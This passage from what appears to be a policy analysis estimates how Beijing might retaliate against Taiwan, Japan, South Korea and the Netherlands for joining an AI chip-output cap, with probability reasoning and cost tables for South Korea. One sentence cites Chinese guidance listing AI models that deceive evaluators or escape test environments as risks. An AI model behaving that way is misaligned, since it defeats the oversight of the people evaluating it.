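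Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a research note on American technology controls, describes a middle path as more likely than either trading the controls away or enforcing them robustly. If that is right, the ban attached to a cap would probably be partial. Even a partial ban would give Beijing more reason to punish the signatories than either of the other arrangements.

### How closely past retaliation followed China's losses

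Beijing's retaliation against the producer states has not been proportional to China's losses. Its harshest measures followed disputes over territory, defence and Taiwan, which cost Chinese industry nothing, while the Dutch and Japanese chip controls of 2023 drew little more than threats.

The argument from losses is stronger for the United States. China banned mineral sales to American buyers one day after Washington widened its chip controls in December 2024. A producer state that joined an American-designed cap could therefore hope that Beijing would again retaliate mainly against Washington. A government that had proposed the cap itself would have less reason to hope for this.

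China's mild response in 2023 is also becoming a less reliable guide, because China now has more ways to withhold materials and more toolmakers of its own. Its response to a cap could also depend on how the signatories describe it. The Dutch and Japanese avoided naming China in 2023, but that would be hard in an agreement that barred sales to it. If members presented the cap as a way to stay ahead of an authoritarian rival, it would look more like the security disputes to which Beijing has responded most harshly.

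The cases suggest roughly an even chance that a given producer state would suffer costly retaliation for joining a cap with a sales ban. The chance might be one in five if China stayed out but could still buy chips, and one in twenty if China were a member. These are rough judgements, since eleven disputes with overlapping causes are too few to give a reliable frequency for any kind of agreement, and none concerned a cap.

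### Beijing's reply to the Amodei proposal

The nearest thing to a test came in September 2026, when Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and for limits on chip sales to China in the same essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made three proposals. AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access to their work. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. None of these steps limits chip production, and Amodei wanted to slow the improvement of AI models without halting their training.

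Amodei also wanted Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines from Chinese buyers, stop smugglers, and limit the computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In the essay, he urged democracies to keep a lead over China "as large as possible", according to NDTV.

China responded within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and an editorial in the state-run *Global Times* described the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Both statements appear in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI".

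Chinese researchers made a more specific complaint. Xiang Ligang told *Global Times* that Amodei accepted that China's cooperation was needed while asking for restrictions on chips, computing power and models that would slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, raised much the same problem in less hostile terms, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to the most advanced computing.

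The Chinese reaction is good evidence that Beijing sees a slowdown tied to chip controls as an attempt to hold China back. *Global Times* aimed its criticism at the chip-control clauses, which supports the view that a cap with a sales ban would provoke China most.

The record is much weaker evidence about a cap without chip clauses. No one presented Beijing with such a version, so its reactions to the two can't be compared. Chinese officials might have objected to that version too, since a slowdown begun now would preserve an American lead. They may also have found the chip clauses a convenient reason to dismiss an unwelcome idea. Their response risked nothing, because Amodei speaks for a company and President Trump had already rejected calls for a slowdown. China had no government to punish, so its harsh words are a poor guide to how it would treat a state that joined a cap.

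Chinese officials share some of the worries behind an output cap. On 13 September, one day after Amodei's essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in an essay of his own that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find software weaknesses on a large scale, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. Chinese technical guidance lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape test environments as risks. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that the guidance is not binding. Beijing might therefore see some benefit in a shared limit, but its concern about foreign AI also gives it a reason to build more of its own.

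### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The two governments kept talking despite the dispute over the essay. They agreed on a new AI dialogue shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, and at the summit Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the channel as a hotline for reporting incidents. He welcomes it but again calls for safety talks with China while "holding the line on export controls".

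After talks in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Two years earlier, the US and China had made a narrower commitment not to leave decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.

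These agreements cover warnings and human control, which don't require either side to give up capacity. They don't limit chip production or the use of computing power. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "globalist regulation" of the technology. A cap that includes China therefore looks unlikely, even though it would be the safest arrangement for the producer states. The talks at least give the two governments a place to discuss one if their views change.

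### Threats while the terms are still open

China could threaten retaliation before a state signs on to the cap. If the threat works, China does not have to carry it out, and a government that has not yet committed itself in public can give way without admitting it. China privately warned Japan at that stage in 2024, while Tokyo was considering tighter controls.

The need for all four producer states makes such threats more attractive, because China might have to frighten off only one. If each state had an 80 per cent chance of resisting, and each decided independently, the chance that all four would resist is

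0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

Even if each of four governments had a 90 per cent chance of staying in the cap, the chance that all four would stay is only about 66 per cent if they decided independently. In reality their decisions would affect one another. One government's refusal to give in could encourage the rest, and one withdrawal could persuade the others that they would be suffering retaliation for a cap that did not work.

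Some of the four states are more useful targets than others. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most advanced logic chips and, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory in AI accelerators. A cap without Taiwan would limit few of these accelerators. If South Korea refused to join, the two largest makers of high-bandwidth memory would be outside the cap. If the Netherlands refused, existing factories elsewhere could still keep to their quotas, and the cap would mainly lack control over machines for new factories.

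Beijing could back up its warnings without a new law by taking longer over rare-earth licences during the talks and letting carmakers complain to their own governments, much as Toyota did in 2024. The truce with Washington expires on 10 January 2027 and the suspension of the minerals ban on 27 January, so negotiations in that period would give China two occasions to act. Analysts told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, that Beijing was prepared to answer further American restrictions in kind.

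China could also reward states for staying out of the cap. It courted the Dutch in 2023 and has promised Taiwanese chip companies better conditions on the mainland. A promise to restore normal yttrium supplies would sway Japan more than most threats.

A recent agreement suggests that China does not punish every step towards a coalition. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that Japan, South Korea and eight other countries, including the United States, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains on 15 November 2026. The declaration does not name China, but its signatories promise to coordinate against economic coercion. A Chinese spokeswoman replied that there should be no "exclusive groupings", but neither Japan nor South Korea is known to have suffered a new penalty for signing. The declaration set up working groups and did not oblige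 anyone to cut sales or production, so a cap would be a much greater provocation.

### Forecasts for the four producer states

The table assumes a cap with at least a partial ban on sales to China, the version most likely to bring retaliation.

| State | Likeliest Chinese measure | Most exposed input or market | What restrains Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | More companies on the export control list, mostly outside chipmaking | Rare-earth magnets and sputtering targets for chip factories | Dependence on TSMC's chips; the wish to attract Taiwanese firms |
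| Japan | Wider use of the 2026 export ban, perhaps against toolmakers | Yttrium and heavy rare earths | Dependence on Japanese photoresists and machines |
| South Korea | Limits on tourism, entertainment and consumer goods; slower licences | Sales of consumer goods to China; inputs for memory factories | Dependence on Korean memory chips |
| Netherlands | Tighter licensing of Nexperia's Chinese plants, or barriers to farm exports | Chips packaged in China; magnets for ASML's suppliers | Dependence on ASML's machines and repairs |

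Taiwan could provoke Beijing by signing as a party, whatever the agreement said about chips. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would probably treat Taiwan's signature on a treaty between states as an assertion of independence. China has taken some of its harshest measures in disputes over sovereignty, and it gave separatism as its reason for listing eight Taiwanese entities in 2025.

Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan could promise to observe a chip agreement and accept inspectors without becoming a party, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan has declared that it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

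The arrangement would work best if China belonged to the agreement and had accepted Taiwan's special status beforehand. If China stayed out, it could still denounce a Taiwanese promise as collusion with Washington, as it did when Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC. But its complaint about sovereignty would be weaker, and Taiwan would have avoided one of the two likely triggers. Taiwan could lower the risk further by putting the limit in its own export and licensing rules. Its February 2026 trade deal with Washington already contains promises to keep advanced chips from China, and Beijing has so far responded to the resulting plan with criticism and invitations.

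Cutting off TSMC's materials would do the most damage, but it would soon leave Chinese electronics makers short of chips as well, so Beijing would probably choose targets that matter less to its own industry. It could also hold military exercises around Taiwan and disrupt shipping without any trade measure.

**Japan.** China has already used much of its power over Japan, so a new threat would carry less weight, but it still has considerable power left. It could also cut off germanium and magnets, or put Tokyo Electron on the watchlist, which would slow the company's supplies without a formal ban.

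Beijing would not need a new legal basis to retaliate, because the January 2026 order is vague enough to cover civilian companies. If Beijing relied on that order and yttrium stayed scarce after Japan joined a cap, nobody outside the ministry could tell whether chips or Taiwan was the reason. One small restraint on Beijing is that Chinese companies rent computing power in Japan. Miller mentions a reported $1.2 billion contract between Tencent and a data centre there.

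**South Korea.** The 2016–2017 boycott is the natural model, since Chinese tourists and shoppers can still easily go elsewhere. China's need for memory chips protected Korean industry then, but a cap with a sales ban could weaken that protection. If the ban covered high-bandwidth memory, China would already have lost the Korean product it would find hardest to replace. It would still buy ordinary memory from Korea, but the Chinese makers CXMT and YMTC are becoming more competitive in that market.

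Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China are another weak point. Chinese officials could inspect them repeatedly, as they did Lotte's supermarkets, or delay their permits. Unlike supermarkets, memory plants supply Chinese manufacturers, so officials would be more likely to harass the owners than to close the plants. China also sold South Korea more yttrium in 2026 while severely restricting Japan's supply, and South Korea could lose that additional supply.

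**The Netherlands.** China has kept its licensing requirement for Nexperia's Chinese plants and could stop their exports again. The effect would be smaller than in 2025, because Nexperia is replacing its lost Chinese capacity and carmakers know which of their parts contain its transistors.

ASML is the main reason for China to hold back from retaliating against the Netherlands. The Dutch government has argued in Washington for the company's right to keep selling to China, and a sales ban would end both that trade and China's reason for restraint. The extent of the ban therefore matters more to the Netherlands than to the other three states. If Dutch engineers could still repair machines in Chinese factories, China would have a strong reason to avoid a serious quarrel.

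### What retaliation might cost South Korea

A simple formula gives a first estimate of the cost:

expected loss = chance of retaliation × yearly cost as a share of GDP × duration in years × GDP.

The Bank of Korea's December 2017 estimate of the tourism damage was about 0.35 per cent of GDP, and the dispute lasted about 15 months, or 1.25 years. South Korea's GDP is now around $1.9 trillion. If China were certain to repeat the boycott, the loss would be

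0.0035 × 1.25 × $1.9 trillion ≈ $8.3 billion.

The next table multiplies this by the rough chances above. Its last column uses the Hyundai Research Institute's higher forecast of 0.5 per cent, which also covered goods.

| Arrangement | Chance | Expected loss at 0.35% | Expected loss at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is a member | 5% | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| China stays out but can still buy | 20% | $1.7 billion | $2.4 billion |
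| Cap with a ban on sales to China | 50% | $4.2 billion | $5.9 billion |

The cap itself would probably cost South Korea more than retaliation would. Suppose, for illustration, that Korean companies would otherwise sell $40 billion worth of memory for AI accelerators a year, and that the cap cuts the quantity by 40 per cent. Over the same 15 months, they would lose $20 billion in sales at unchanged prices, almost five times the expected loss from retaliation in the worst of the three cases. With the same percentage cut, the two losses would be equal only if annual sales of AI memory were otherwise about $8.3 billion. Actual sales are almost certainly higher, since South Korea exported around $170 billion worth of chips in 2025.

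The comparison exaggerates the cost of the cap. Prices would rise as supply fell, and a 67 per cent increase would keep revenue level after a 40 per cent cut. Factories could also switch to ordinary memory, which is in short supply. Lost sales also overstate the loss of GDP, because part of the revenue pays for imported machines and materials. The cap might still cost Seoul more than another boycott.

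These calculations assume that harm builds up evenly, which is roughly true of missing tourists but not of a material that chip factories cannot do without. Suppose Korean factories hold six months' supply of one and can find no other source. If China withholds it for five months, production continues and the factories mainly pay to rebuild their stocks. If China withholds it for nine months, production stops for the last three. At about $14 billion a month, Korea would lose roughly $42 billion in chip exports, five times the loss from a repeat of the whole 2017 boycott.

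A one-in-ten chance of such a stoppage would add $4.2 billion to the expected loss, as much as an even chance of another boycott. An average of past disputes leaves out this risk because China has not yet stopped South Korea's chip production. The example is deliberately extreme, since it assumes that every Korean chip line halts at once and nobody finds a substitute in nine months. Japan's chipmakers have lasted longer than that without a confirmed stoppage. China would also lose much of its own memory supply, which gives it a strong reason not to go that far.

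National averages also obscure heavy losses at individual companies. The 2017 boycott did little harm to the Korean economy as a whole, but it drove Lotte's supermarkets out of China. A Korean memory maker that ran out of one material could be hit similarly, and its customers abroad would be short of chips even if the rest of the Korean economy was barely affected.
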